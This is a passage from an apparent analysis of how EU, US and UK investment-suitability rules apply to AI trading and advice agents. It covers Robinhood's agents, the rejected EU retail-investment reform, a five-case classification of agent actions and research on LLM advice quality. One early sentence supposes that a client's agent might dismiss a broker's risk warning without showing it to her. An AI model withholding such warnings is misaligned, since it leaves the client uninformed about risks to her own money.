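Missing information prevents a firm from giving advice under the suitability test, but it does not prevent a sale without advice under the appropriateness test. ESMA's text of Article 25 allows both warnings to follow a standard format and does not require the firm to refuse the sale. How well the appropriateness test protects the client therefore depends largely on whether she reads the warning and acts on it.

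The firm must record the result of the assessment, any warning it gave, whether the client asked to proceed and, where relevant, whether the firm accepted the request. An auditor could use this record to find every sale that followed a warning. A high share of such sales would be a reason to look at how the agent presents its warnings, though it would not prove a breach.

Clients' own agents create a new problem for the test. A client might let her agent answer a broker's questions. A capable model would pass almost any quiz on financial products, so the broker would learn nothing from its answers about what she understands. The agent might also dismiss the warning without showing it to her.

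The suitability test, unlike the appropriateness test, has a rule for human representatives. If one person represents another, the firm assesses the client's finances and objectives, but the representative's knowledge and experience. When a daughter manages her father's savings, for example, she is the one who has to understand the risks. The rule refers to a natural person or to a "person authorised" to trade for the client, and software is neither. On this reading, a firm may not count an AI agent's knowledge as the client's. It should question the client directly and make sure that any warning reaches the client.

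### The execution-only exemption

A client's own order is exempt from the appropriateness test only if the product is non-complex, the firm complies with the rules on conflicts of interest, and the firm tells the client that it will not assess appropriateness. The exemption does not cover a new loan to pay for the investment.

Non-complex products include shares in companies listed on a regulated market, ordinary bonds and most UCITS, the standard type of EU investment fund for the public. The list excludes bonds that contain a derivative (a contract whose value depends on another asset) or a structure that makes the risk hard to understand. A product that the list does not name can still qualify if it meets six criteria:

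- It is not one of certain derivatives and similar instruments.
- The client can frequently sell it at a publicly available market price or an independently validated one.
- She cannot lose more than she paid for it.
- It contains no clause that could fundamentally change its risk or payout.
- It has no exit charge that makes it hard to sell in practice.
- The public can get enough information about it for an average retail client to understand it.

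A program could check most of these against a product's terms, though the last one requires judgement.

A non-complex product can still be risky. Our client could order $30,000 of shares in one small listed company, and the firm could buy them without asking about her finances. Shares are easy to understand, and the exemption assumes she has decided for herself what she wants.

That assumption is weaker when an agent has influenced the client's decision. According to a recital in MiFID II, an order is not at the client's initiative if she places it in response to a personalised message from the firm meant to influence her about a specific product. If a deployer's agent tells her that a certain share matches her goals and she replies "buy it", the exemption should not apply. The message may also amount to advice, in which case the firm owes her the full suitability test.

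### The three levels compared

| | Suitability | Appropriateness | Execution-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Investment advice or portfolio management | Other investment services | A client's own order for a non-complex product |
| Facts required | Knowledge and experience, financial situation, objectives | Knowledge and experience | None for a test |
| Result of failure | No recommendation or discretionary trade | A warning, after which the client may ask to proceed | If a condition is not met, the appropriateness test applies |
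| Record | Suitability statement before advised trades, periodic reports for managed portfolios | Result, warnings, the client's request to proceed and the firm's response | The client agreement and, as evidence, the notice that the firm made no assessment |
| Nearest US duty | The care obligation of Regulation Best Interest, or an adviser's fiduciary duty | No general equivalent | An order the broker did not recommend, to which Rule 2090 still applies |

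The EU column headings describe services, but a conversation with an agent can move from one service to another within a few messages. The deployer therefore needs to record which test the agent applied to each transaction and why.

### The reform that Parliament rejected

The EU nearly changed these tests in 2026. In May 2023, the Commission proposed the Retail Investment Strategy, a package meant to bring more households into capital markets. It consisted of a directive amending MiFID II and four other laws, and a regulation on the key information document, a short factsheet for packaged investment products. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal on December 18, 2025, according to the European Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors*.

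The deal would have relaxed the suitability test for simple, diversified, low-cost products. Under the Commission's original proposal, independent advisers who recommended only such products would not have had to ask about a client's knowledge, experience or existing portfolio.

Supporters of a lighter test hoped that fewer questions would make it easier for people to start investing. More than 70% of EU citizens have never invested in financial products, according to *Making investors out of Europeans* (2026), a statement from Renew Europe, the liberal group in the European Parliament. The group says this is because people think investing is risky or don't know that they can do it, reasons that have little to do with the length of a questionnaire.

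A cheap, diversified share fund can still be wrong for a client, as it is for our house buyer. The 2023 proposal largely avoided this problem because it kept the questions about finances and objectives, so an adviser would still have asked when she needed the money and what she owed. The greater risk was to a client who already held most of her savings in shares, since an adviser who did not ask about her portfolio might have sold her more shares.

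By summer 2026, officials were planning for the directive to become law. In its *Request to ESMA for technical advice* (2026), the European Commission expected publication by January 2027 and application from July 2029. A news agency report in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte* said Parliament's approval was considered a formality.

On November 12, Parliament adopted the regulation but rejected the deal on the directive. *Plenary round-up* (EPRS, 2026), from Parliament's research service, confirms both results, and Renew Europe put the margin at 15 votes. Opponents had conflicting reasons. Austria's Social Democratic party (SPÖ, 2026) said its group in Parliament voted against the deal because it did not put protecting small investors first. Mulder (2026), in *EU Friday*, a newsletter strongly critical of the fund industry, reports that the industry's trade body, EFAMA, asked members to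 reject the deal and complained about the compliance burden. The investor group Better Finance thought even a weakened deal was better than the existing law.

The file is now with the Council. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, the Council has no deadline for adopting its own position and sending it to Parliament for a second reading. By December 4, Mulder had described a paper called "RIS Essentials", which proposed to revive the directive without its new test for commissions, its value-for-money checks by distributors and some of its other cost controls. The Commission's advisory group of financial services users called this "a surrender of financial industry accountability". The deletions Mulder lists don't include the lighter suitability test, so that test could return if the Council and Parliament agree on a shorter directive.

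For now, Article 25 applies as it stands, so an agent that recommends only cheap index funds must still consider the client's knowledge and experience, finances and objectives. The regulation that Parliament adopted will change product disclosure instead. It adds a "Product at a glance" section to the key information document and makes risks, costs and expected returns easier to find, which should also help an agent compare products.

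ESMA separately plans to simplify both tests, following its March 2026 report on clients' experience of investing. The European Commission describes this work as one of ESMA's flagship projects for reducing the burden on firms. ESMA can revise its guidelines without waiting for the directive, so its advice on questionnaires and warnings may change first. It cannot change the underlying law, including the ban on making a recommendation when required information is missing.

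## Deciding when an agent owes the duty

Most of these duties begin when a firm recommends an investment or manages a client's portfolio. Before designing the client profile, the checks or the records, a deployer therefore has to decide whether its agent does either. If the deployer decides the agent only carries out orders, it has little reason to ask the client with $30,000 when she will need her money.

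Meeting the duty costs money, so the deployer also has a reason to argue that its agent doesn't owe it. It can argue that the agent made no recommendation, because a model only generated text in reply to a question. It can then argue that the agent made no decision, because the client gave the instruction. If both arguments succeed, a client can own a fund that she did not choose, and the law will not treat anyone as having chosen it for her.

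### Robinhood Agents

The largest test of these arguments so far is at Robinhood, a US broker with roughly 29 million clients. In late September 2026, it began giving all of them access to trading agents. According to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026), no other broker had released an agent for non-technical users on that scale.

A Robinhood client names her agent, chooses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and types instructions in plain English, which can be as simple as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". She can also set up a "Loop", which checks the market every morning and trades when certain conditions hold, or runs all night looking for opportunities. Robinhood gives the agent its own trading account and lets the client limit how much it can trade at a time. She can choose whether the agent needs her approval before each transaction.

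Roberts reports that Robinhood does not consider hosting these agents to be giving financial advice. The company compares the agents' suggestions and actions to what a client might get from the internet or a friend.

The comparison works for the Ford order, because the client has chosen the share and the amount, and the agent does the job of an order form. It works badly for an overnight Loop, where the client may have chosen neither and the agent can buy shares while she is asleep. A friend might suggest a share but doesn't usually buy it for her.

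Robinhood has a stronger case for the tool it released in May 2026, which lets technical users connect their own agents through MCP, a common standard for linking AI models to outside software. The client brings another company's agent, and the broker may never see what the client told it. More than 150,000 clients had opened accounts for such agents by late September, and eToro, Public and Coinbase offer similar connections. With Robinhood Agents, by contrast, the broker chooses which models to offer, provides the interface and some of the data, and plans to charge for use.

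By late September, agents of all kinds were making nearly 30 million transactions a day on Robinhood. That would be about 200 a day per account if spread over 150,000 accounts. No client could sensibly approve each one, so how the law treats trades the client hasn't individually approved matters a great deal.

### What US law leaves open

On June 23, 2026, three months before Robinhood Agents, seven members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about clients who connect third-party agents to brokerage accounts. Brokers had said in their disclosures that they do not control, supervise, monitor or recommend these agents, and do not guarantee that an agent's output is suitable.

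The members asked whether a client's decision to use such an agent limits or removes the broker's obligations, including those under Regulation Best Interest. They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether Congress needed to change the law. They requested answers by July 31. Two months after that date, Roberts still found it unclear who would be liable if an agent's trading went wrong.

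A broker cannot disclaim a duty it owes, but a disclaimer can be evidence of whether the broker made a recommendation. In its 2019 release on Regulation Best Interest, the SEC looked mainly at the communication. A message is more likely to be a recommendation if a client could reasonably take it as a call to action, if it would reasonably influence her to trade a particular security, and if the firm has tailored it to her. An agent that reads a client's bank statements and tells her to buy a named fund fits this description, whatever the deployer has written in its terms of use.

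In a 1999 US disciplinary case against a broker named Rafael Pinchas, the SEC treated trades that a client had not specifically authorised as implicitly recommended. If the same reasoning applies to software, an agent that trades without sending any message needs a reasonable basis for the trade, just as it would for a suggestion.

Robinhood could reply that Pinchas chose those trades himself, whereas its clients' trades are chosen by their own agents. The dispute then depends on whose agent it is. The client has named it, picked the model and set the limits. But a deployer that writes the agent's standing instructions, selects its data sources and places its orders probably has more influence over which shares the agent buys than a client who typed one sentence. When the client connects an agent from elsewhere, the broker has much less influence, and the agent's developer has more.

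In April 2026, SEC staff addressed a related problem in a statement on interfaces for trading crypto assets. Discretion built into the software can affect how the law treats such an interface. This idea applies well to agents, since a Loop that picks shares has far more discretion than a screen that passes on an order. The rest of the statement is less applicable to Robinhood's agent because it concerns crypto trading, staff views have no legal force, and Robinhood is already a registered broker. The open question for Robinhood is whether its agent makes recommendations, not whether it needs a licence to handle orders.

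Discretion also helps separate brokers from advisers. A broker may give advice without registering as an adviser if the advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and the broker receives no special compensation for it. In 2019, the SEC interpreted that phrase to exclude unlimited discretion over a client's account but to allow some limited discretion, such as choosing when to place an order or buying within specific parameters set by the client.

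A Loop that buys one named fund whenever its price falls by 2% seems to fit within those parameters. An overnight search for opportunities looks more like portfolio management by an adviser. Robinhood also plans to bill clients at the standard rate per token (the unit of text that a model processes), and a regulator would have to decide whether clients are paying for computing or advice.

### The UK approach: judging the activity

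UK regulators have answered this question more directly than the SEC. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how UK financial firms treat their clients, can authorise and supervise only companies inside the regulatory perimeter. The finance ministry, HM Treasury, defines that perimeter. A company is inside it if it carries on a specified activity, for a specified product, "by way of business", whatever technology it uses.

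The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. His report, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), known as the Mills Review, was published on July 6, 2026. Mills uses the five user roles from Feng and his co-authors, which range from operator to observer. He concludes that the duties on firms and their managers work well while the client or employee still decides, but become harder to apply once people only approve or observe.

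The boundary of regulated activity becomes a problem sooner. A general-purpose chatbot can influence a client's choice of pension without clearly carrying on a regulated activity, and the client may have no formal route to compensation if the choice is bad. Mills also expects business models to blur this boundary. A chatbot company could earn referral fees or charge fund providers for prominent placement, and its service could come to resemble a broker's before regulators adapt.

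He recommends that the FCA review general-purpose models outside the regulatory perimeter within three to six months. The review would cover how the line between advice and guidance applies in conversation, and how "by way of business" applies to a tool that people use for everything from recipes to mortgages. In an interview reported in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*, he also urged the government to examine whether financial rules should cover the use of models such as ChatGPT and Claude. None of this binds a deployer yet. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) notes that the Mills Review is a report to the FCA's board and changes no rules.

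When Mills wrote, he had not seen technology companies trying to make financial services a core business. By autumn, regulators were preparing for agents that could move clients' money. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the FCA and the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators. Its *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), published on October 30, set out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. In a joint letter to ministers on November 16, the regulators described what they expect of companies launching these agents (DRCF, 2026). Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quotes their complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open".

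In *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published on November 24, the FCA told technology companies that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation. An agent can bring its deployer inside the regulatory perimeter without handling any money, because the activities listed by Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, include financial advice and financial promotions. *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (Stan, 2026) is therefore slightly too simple in placing the line where an agent stops giving information and starts acting, for example by moving money or arranging a loan.

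Albu reports that the FCA expects AI providers to explain the limits of the financial information and advice their models generate, and to support those explanations with operational safeguards. Such disclaimers do not replace authorisation. The FCA also warned that a product that does not need authorisation at launch may need it later. A deployer should therefore repeat its assessment whenever it gives the agent a new tool or permission. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that on November 30 the regulator added examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits.

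### A procedure with five cases

A deployer needs to classify each message and each transaction, rather than classify the agent once, because its role can change. Mills describes how a client may begin by asking an application about a product and later let it compare options, recommend one and act on it.

The first "yes" to the questions below, asked in order, determines which case applies to an agent. They run from the most discretion to the least, so an agent that explains a fund and then buys it on its own initiative falls under the stricter case.

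1. **Acts at its own discretion.** Did the agent place a trade whose product it chose itself, without the client's approval of that trade? With our client's $30,000, it picks a fund and buys it overnight.
2. **Acts within set limits.** Did it place a trade under an instruction that already fixed the product and left only details such as timing? She tells it to put $500 into a named money-market fund each month, on whichever day the price is lowest.
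3. **Recommends.** Did it suggest that this client take or refrain from a particular action? It names one money-market fund for her house deposit, or prepares the order and asks her to approve it.
4. **Ranks.** Did it sort or filter products? She asks for all money-market funds in order of cost.
5. **Explains.** If none of these applies, it has only given information, such as how a money-market fund works.

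The table shows the main duty in each case for investments. It assumes that the deployer holds whatever licence it needs.

| Case | US | EU | UK | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at its own discretion | Adviser's fiduciary duty | Suitability test, as portfolio management | Suitability rules | Who is the manager when the client brings her own agent |
| Acts within set limits | Know-your-customer rule, plus best interest if the agent's remaining choices count as recommendations | Appropriateness test, or none for an execution-only order | Appropriateness rules for some products, and the Consumer Duty | How much choice turns a limited instruction into discretion |
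| Recommends | Regulation Best Interest for a broker, fiduciary duty for an adviser | Suitability test, as investment advice | Suitability rules | Whether a general-purpose chatbot company is in the business of advice |
| Ranks | Usually no best-interest duty if the client sets the criteria | Usually no suitability test if the list is not personal | Consumer Duty, or the rules on targeted support | Whether the agent's own choice of criteria makes the list a recommendation |
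| Explains | No best-interest duty from the explanation alone | No suitability or appropriateness test | Consumer Duty | Whether personal context turns an explanation into advice |

The UK's Consumer Duty requires authorised firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail clients. Unlike the US and EU tests, it applies even when the firm makes no recommendation. A UK bank whose agent only explains products must still avoid causing foreseeable harm and help clients understand the products. A technology company outside the regulatory perimeter does not owe this duty, even if its chatbot gives the same explanation.

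#### Explaining, ranking and recommending

EU law treats a suggestion as a personal recommendation if it concerns a particular investment and the firm either presents that investment as suitable for the client or bases the suggestion on the client's circumstances. "This fund would suit your house deposit" is therefore a personal recommendation, while "Money-market funds are easy to sell" is an explanation. UK law uses a similar idea, and Aveni's *Does agentic AI count as regulated advice* concludes that it sometimes does, depending on what the agent does.

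Language models make this line harder to draw because they often have information about the client from earlier conversations. Suppose she mentioned her house purchase last week and today asks what people do with $30,000. If the agent gives a general list but leaves out share funds because of the house, it has used her circumstances without saying so. An auditor who read only today's answer would see an explanation. According to Albu, the FCA acknowledges that personalised context makes these questions complex.

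A test based on circumstances could also give a deployer a reason to learn as little as possible about its clients. EU law limits this incentive, because an agent that calls a fund "right for you" is giving advice even if it knows nothing about the client. The US test has a similar effect, because urging a client to buy a share can trigger the duty even if the agent has asked her nothing.

How a ranking should be classified depends mainly on who chose the criteria. If the client asks for funds in order of cost, the agent is sorting a list. But if she asks for "the best funds" and the agent decides what "best" means, the top result is close to a recommendation, particularly if there is a "buy" button next to it. A deployer can keep a ranking out of the third case by asking the client to choose the criteria and showing them above the list.

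The UK also has an intermediate category called targeted support. Authorised firms may suggest products designed for a group of people with common characteristics, such as savers who hold a lot of cash, without advising each person individually. An agent that takes one client's full circumstances into account goes beyond targeted support. Mills notes that authorised firms may therefore be unable to offer help as personal as an unregulated chatbot's.

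#### Limits on money and limits on choice

An instruction can limit how much the agent spends without limiting what it buys. Our client could tell it to keep $28,000 in cash for the deposit and invest the other $2,000 in anything. This protects her deposit, since an agent that cannot borrow can lose no more than $2,000. But the agent still has full discretion over that $2,000, so its trades belong in the first case. Robinhood's limit on trade size likewise reduces the possible harm, but it isn't evidence that the client chose the trades.

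EU regulators took a strict view of automatic trading in 2012, when ESMA advised that a firm is managing a portfolio if it automatically executes trading signals for a client who takes no action on each trade. A Loop that selects its own trades looks very similar. One that follows a precise rule written by the client is harder to classify, because she has made the investment decision in advance and the software only carries it out when the rule's conditions are met.

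If an agent chooses a fund, prepares the order and asks the client to confirm it, the agent has recommended the fund rather than traded at its own discretion. The confirmation button lets the client object, but the deployer still owes her a suitability or best-interest assessment.

#### Making the classification auditable

For most transactions, a deployer can answer the first two questions with ordinary software that checks whether the client's instruction named the product and whether she approved the order. Telling a recommendation from an explanation requires judgement about language, so the deployer might use a second model to label messages and have staff check a sample.

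The deployer should assign the case before the agent replies or trades, and save it with the instruction that supports it. A transaction with no recorded case would breach this procedure, as would a trade labelled "within set limits" when the client's instruction named no product. If staff read 200 messages labelled "explains" and find that 30 tell the client to buy something, the labelling has failed and the deployer has probably missed duties it owed.

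### Judging by activity or by label

With a trigger based on labels, a company that describes its agent as an information tool knows before launch whether the duty applies, and it doesn't have to analyse every sentence the model produces. It can also tell the client simply that the tool does not give advice and that she should decide for herself. A trigger based on activity is less predictable, because the same model can explain in one conversation and recommend in the next.

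A tool's label is a poor test of whether the duty applies, because the company that would owe the duty writes it. Clients also take little notice of the label. *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (FCA, 2026) reports that around 26% of people surveyed trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, with limited awareness that they would lack the usual formal routes to redress. The research covered more than 5,000 users of UK financial services. A notice that a tool is not an adviser does little to protect people who rely on it as one.

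Labels also distort competition. Suppose a bank and a chatbot company make the same suggestion about the same fund, but only the bank has to assess suitability. The chatbot company can then charge less, and clients will move to it and lose the protection of a suitability assessment.

Genasci Smith and colleagues want a duty of loyalty for consumer agents, particularly in areas such as finance and health care. This duty would depend less on the trigger. Even if an agent only ranked funds, the duty would protect the client from a ranking that secretly favoured the deployer's partners. But it would not specify how much the deployer must know about her, so the suitability test would still need its own trigger.

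The main argument against a wide trigger is that it could harm people who get no advice now. Only 9% of people in the UK use traditional financial advice, and Mills estimates that £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts. If savers moved that money to accounts paying two percentage points more, they would earn an extra £6 billion a year. An agent that pointed this out could do a lot of good, but a company might withdraw it if each message required a licence and a full assessment. Aveni warns that drawing the boundary too widely or too early could make it harder for firms to provide cheaper support. UK Finance (2025), the banking industry's trade body, opposed premature rules for agents and asked regulators to concentrate on points of genuine uncertainty.

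The five cases reduce this drawback because they impose light duties or none on explanations and client-led rankings. Those two services could provide much of the benefit that supporters of wider access want. If our client's account pays 1% and a ranking leads her to one that pays 4%, she gains about $600 over eight months. If she followed a mistaken recommendation to buy a share fund and it then fell by 30%, she would lose $9,000. The case for a full assessment is therefore much stronger for recommendations than for rankings.

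An agent also makes the assessment cheaper. A human adviser might charge for an hour spent learning about a client, while an agent can ask the same questions in a few minutes at almost no cost. When a deployer is unsure whether a message is a ranking or a recommendation, it can usually afford to treat it as a recommendation. Obtaining a licence and accepting liability remain expensive, even with better software. Mills suggests lowering those costs by regulating specific activities without requiring full authorisation. A government could use that approach for agents that recommend only simple savings products, while keeping the full duty for an agent that trades at its own discretion.

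## Collecting the client's circumstances

A deployer whose agent recommends or trades needs facts that most clients don't volunteer. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write the messages they would send to an AI model for help with money, assuming it had no information about them. The descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words, and only 34% gave a dollar amount. Only 6% of respondents mentioned liquidity, meaning how easily they could get at their money. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mentioned it in 84% of its replies, largely because it tends to recommend an emergency fund. That is sound general advice, but the model gave it without information on whether the client already had one.

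Software may ask clients too few questions about their circumstances. The SEC's *Observations from Examinations of Advisers that Provide Electronic Investment Advice* (2021) covers robo-advisers, which commonly collect facts through online questionnaires. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Finds Widespread Deficiencies Among Robo-Advisors* (2021), SEC staff found that some firms "relied on just a few data points" to form their advice. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Division of Examinations Staff Issues Risk Alert* reports that nearly all the advisers examined received a deficiency letter, but the staff also looked at matters such as marketing, so the letters don't show that nearly all the questionnaires were inadequate.

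### From the planned action to a dated profile

The procedure starts with what the agent is about to do, because that determines what it has to know.

1. Decide which facts the action needs. The deployer writes a list for each type of action before launch. Moving cash to an insured savings account needs few facts, while trading with most of a client's savings needs nearly all of them. ESMA lets firms collect less for simpler products and services, but they must still meet the same standard of suitability.
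2. Ask for each missing fact as an amount, a date or an event. ESMA advises firms to ask what loss a client would accept over a given period, not whether she feels comfortable with risk.
3. Check her answers against each other, against her request and against her earlier answers. If two of them conflict, the agent asks her which is right.
4. Show her a short summary to correct and confirm. She confirms the facts only. ESMA warns firms not to make clients confirm that a product is suitable, because that judgement is the firm's job.
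5. Date each fact separately and save its source. A date of birth never changes, but a salary can change next week.
6. Ask again after a set time, or after an event such as a new job, a birth, a separation or retirement. ESMA leaves the interval to the firm, but suggests more frequent updates for clients whose profiles allow riskier products.

The stop rule applies throughout. If a needed fact is missing, out of date or conflicts with another, the agent must not make a recommendation or a discretionary trade. It can still explain products, ask again, refer the client to a person, or suggest a narrower action for which it has all the facts. Clients can still order a sale themselves when their profile has expired, because the rule should not lock them into an investment.

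ESMA says questionnaires should generally not let clients skip questions, particularly about their finances. In a conversation, a client can change the subject, so the software that enforces the stop rule also has to track which fields are still empty.

### A client who asks to trade with $20,000

Suppose a different client, who also has $30,000 in savings, tells her agent to trade with $20,000 of it. She needs $15,000 within 18 months and owes $8,000 on a credit card at 22% interest, but she mentions neither.

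| Question | Her answer | Most she can put at risk |
|---|---|---|
| What savings do you have, including accounts elsewhere? | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| What large payments do you expect in the next five years, and when? | $15,000 within 18 months | $15,000 |
| What do you owe, and at what interest rates? | $8,000 at 22% | $7,000 |
| If your pay stopped, what would you live on? | Her partner's salary | $7,000 |
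| How much of this money could you accept losing in a year? | "Half of it" | $7,000 |

She could lose up to $7,000 of her $30,000 and still make the $15,000 payment and clear the $8,000 card balance. If she traded with $20,000, a 35% fall would lose her the full $7,000, and a single share can fall that far in a day. The $8,000 should go to the card, where it saves her $1,760 a year in interest.

Her answer about lost pay could have lowered the limit. With no partner and living costs of $2,000 a month, she would need $6,000 for a three-month reserve, leaving only $1,000 to trade with. Her tolerance for loss could also lower the limit. If she would accept losing no more than $1,000, and the investment could plausibly fall by 30%, the limit would be about $3,300. But a greater willingness to lose money can't raise the limit above $7,000, because she would still have to make the payment and repay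 the debt.

The agent should explain that $20,000 is more than her other answers allow, and ask whether any of them is wrong or has changed. If she can postpone the payment for five years, her circumstances are different and the agent should update her profile, but it should keep the limit unchanged if she says only that she is keen to trade.

The agent must not coach the client towards a more convenient answer. ESMA suggests that firms look for profiles that change too often, or that change just before a recommended investment. An auditor could list every trade that the client's profile would have ruled out a week earlier, then read the conversations that led to the profile change.

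### Willingness to lose money and ability to lose it

Canadian rules require firms to assess risk tolerance and risk capacity separately. In December 2025, Canada's securities regulators (the CSA) and the body that oversees its investment dealers (CIRO) published *Client Focused Reforms* (2025), a review of 105 firms. Wealth Professional's *One risk profile fits all clients is dead* reports that many of them still acted as if only tolerance mattered, although the rules had applied for nearly four years.

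AI models can make the same mistake even when they are given all the facts. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) created 1,000 artificial clients whose age, income, savings and other facts varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, built each client a portfolio from the same 20 products. Ross and Lo then fitted simpler statistical models to find which facts predicted the portfolios. For most of the OpenAI models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight and income for very little. GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly.

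Ross and Lo acknowledge that there is no correct share for each fact, but a portfolio that hardly responds to income or time horizon is hard to call suitable. Human advisers do not set a high standard either. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (Feng, Li and Liu, 2025) cites research on Canadian households in which the adviser's characteristics explained more of the variation in portfolios than the client's did.

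A deployer can avoid part of this problem by calculating capacity outside the model. The calculation only subtracts a payment and a debt from a balance, and an auditor can repeat it. The model can then help the client choose investments within the $7,000.

### How far to trust one answer about risk

The capacity figures are amounts and dates, which a client can check. Her attitude to risk is much harder to measure. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) uses a US survey that asked 3,712 people the same four-option question about risk in 2007 and 2009. Of these, 41% changed their answer, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.47. Some people's attitudes may really have changed, because the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. But in a six-month retest of 171 people, with no crisis, 36% still changed their answer by at least two points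 on a scale from 0 to 10.

Replacing a question about willingness to take risks with a game or a lottery would probably make the measurement worse. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. They estimated reliability, the share of variation between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for such questions and 0.25 for behavioural tasks. Different measures also agreed poorly with one another.

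Answers about risk are weak predictors of what people do with their money. In US survey data from 2022, Bakshi and colleagues found that one extra point on the 0–10 scale was associated with only 0.9 percentage points more in shares, other factors being equal. In *Know Your Clients' behaviours*, Thompson, Feng and colleagues (2020) used a year of records to sort 23,970 clients of a Canadian dealer into five groups by how they traded. One group traded often and in large amounts, while another mostly made withdrawals, yet average recorded risk tolerance across the groups ranged only from 2.95 to 3.19 on a five-point scale. The answers may still be accurate, because habit and advisers also affect what people hold, so a client's portfolio may not show what she wants.

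AI models' recommendations nevertheless depend heavily on the answer. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven recent models the profiles of 800 real households, changing only the risk answer between what each person had said in 2007 and in 2009. Where the two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by 0.6 to 4.2 points. A 30-point swing shifts $6,000 of the $20,000 our client wants to trade with, but only $2,100 if a capacity limit holds the amount to $7,000, so a firm limit also reduces the damage from an unreliable answer.

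To estimate how much weight the answer deserves, the researchers used a formula from psychological testing:

estimated attitude = p + λ(a − p), where λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

Here a is the client's answer, and p is the answer that her age, income and other facts would predict. ρ is the question's reliability, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that those facts explain. With ρ = 0.47 and R² = 0.21, λ is 0.33, so if her answer moves up one level, the estimate should rise by only a third of a level. By this standard, the models reacted 2.4 to 3.3 times too strongly. That range depends on assumptions about how each model would treat a perfectly reliable answer, and it would be lower if some of the changes between 2007 and 2009 were real.

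Only she can say how much she is willing to lose, so discounting her answer in this way overrides her wishes if she meant what she said. When the researchers added a warning that the answer was unreliable, the models raised the average stock share for people who had refused all financial risk from 4% to 22%.

Asking the client about a changed answer works better than the warning. In a scripted test with 200 of the households, the client gave a different answer from last time and the adviser asked her about it. When she said she had picked the wrong answer, the unwanted swing in the advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When she said the change was deliberate, the advice still responded fully to it. The warning cut the swing only to 17.8 points and halved the response to real changes. The test is a best case, since the researchers supplied the question and the client's replies were perfectly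 clear, but it is good support for comparing new answers with old ones in the third step.

### Questionnaire, conversation or inference

A deployer can collect facts with fixed questions, in free conversation, or by inference from the client's accounts and messages. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested the conversational method on 64 recruits, 60 of whom produced usable data. Each participant played an investor described in a short written story that implied three preferences, such as a liking for regular dividends. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, generated the questions and determined when it had enough information.

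The model captured 70% of the preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert and 50% for guessing. For the risk-taking investor, it captured only 53%, compared with 89% for the expert. Some participants confused terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and the model sometimes recorded preferences that contradicted what participants had said.

Participants then discussed four stocks with the model and ranked them. The researchers measured how closely each ranking correlated with an expert's, with 1 being a perfect match. The average correlation was 0.11 without a profile, 0.48 when the model had captured more than half of the preferences, and −0.23 when it had not. A wrong profile was therefore worse than none. Yet participants rated the personalised and unpersonalised advisers about the same on most questions, so a deployer shouldn't take a client's satisfaction as evidence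 that the profile is accurate.

Today's more capable models would probably make fewer recording errors than Llama 3.1 8B, but a client who misunderstands a term will still give a wrong answer. The 2026 experiments use stronger models but supply the client's words in advance, so they don't show how well a current model interviews a real person. They do suggest that complete information helps. When Choukhmane and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a structured account of each person's finances, its advice relied less on rules of thumb and kept spending steadier after a shock. But they also told the model to act in the client's best interest, which may explain some of the improvement.

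An agent can infer some facts accurately from a client's accounts, but the accounts are nearly useless for inferring others. A bank feed shows our client's balance and card interest without any effort from her, but it can't show a payment she hasn't yet made. Past trades are a poor substitute for asking about risk. *Measuring Financial Advice* (2021) describes a way to compare the risk levels a client states in a questionnaire with those in her portfolio. A gap between the two gives the agent reason to ask the client about it rather than overwrite her answer.

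| | Fixed questionnaire | Conversation | Inference from accounts and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good for amounts and dates, weaker for attitude to risk | Can clear up confusion, but the model may record things she didn't say | Good for balances and debts, poor for plans and wishes |
| Burden | Moderate, with some irrelevant questions | Higher: about five minutes for three preferences in the 2025 experiment | Almost none |
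| Privacy | She sees each fact she gives | She may reveal more than the agent needs | The agent sees much that the action doesn't need |
| Ease of audit | High, because the wording is fixed | Lower, because someone must read transcripts | Low, unless the agent saves a source for each inference |

It is probably best for the agent to use fixed wording when asking for the facts that set limits, and conversation to explain the questions and sort out contradictions. If the client agrees, the agent can fill in balances and debts from account data. ESMA already expects firms that pre-fill answers from a client's past transactions to use only objective, reliable information and to let her correct it.

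### The privacy objection

A duty to know the client gives a deployer a reason to monitor the client. Genasci Smith and colleagues note that broad access to data makes an agent more useful but also lets it infer things the client never disclosed, such as illness, cognitive decline or financial distress. The common protocols that connect agents to other software neither require data minimisation (collecting only what a task needs) nor restrict commercial use of the data.

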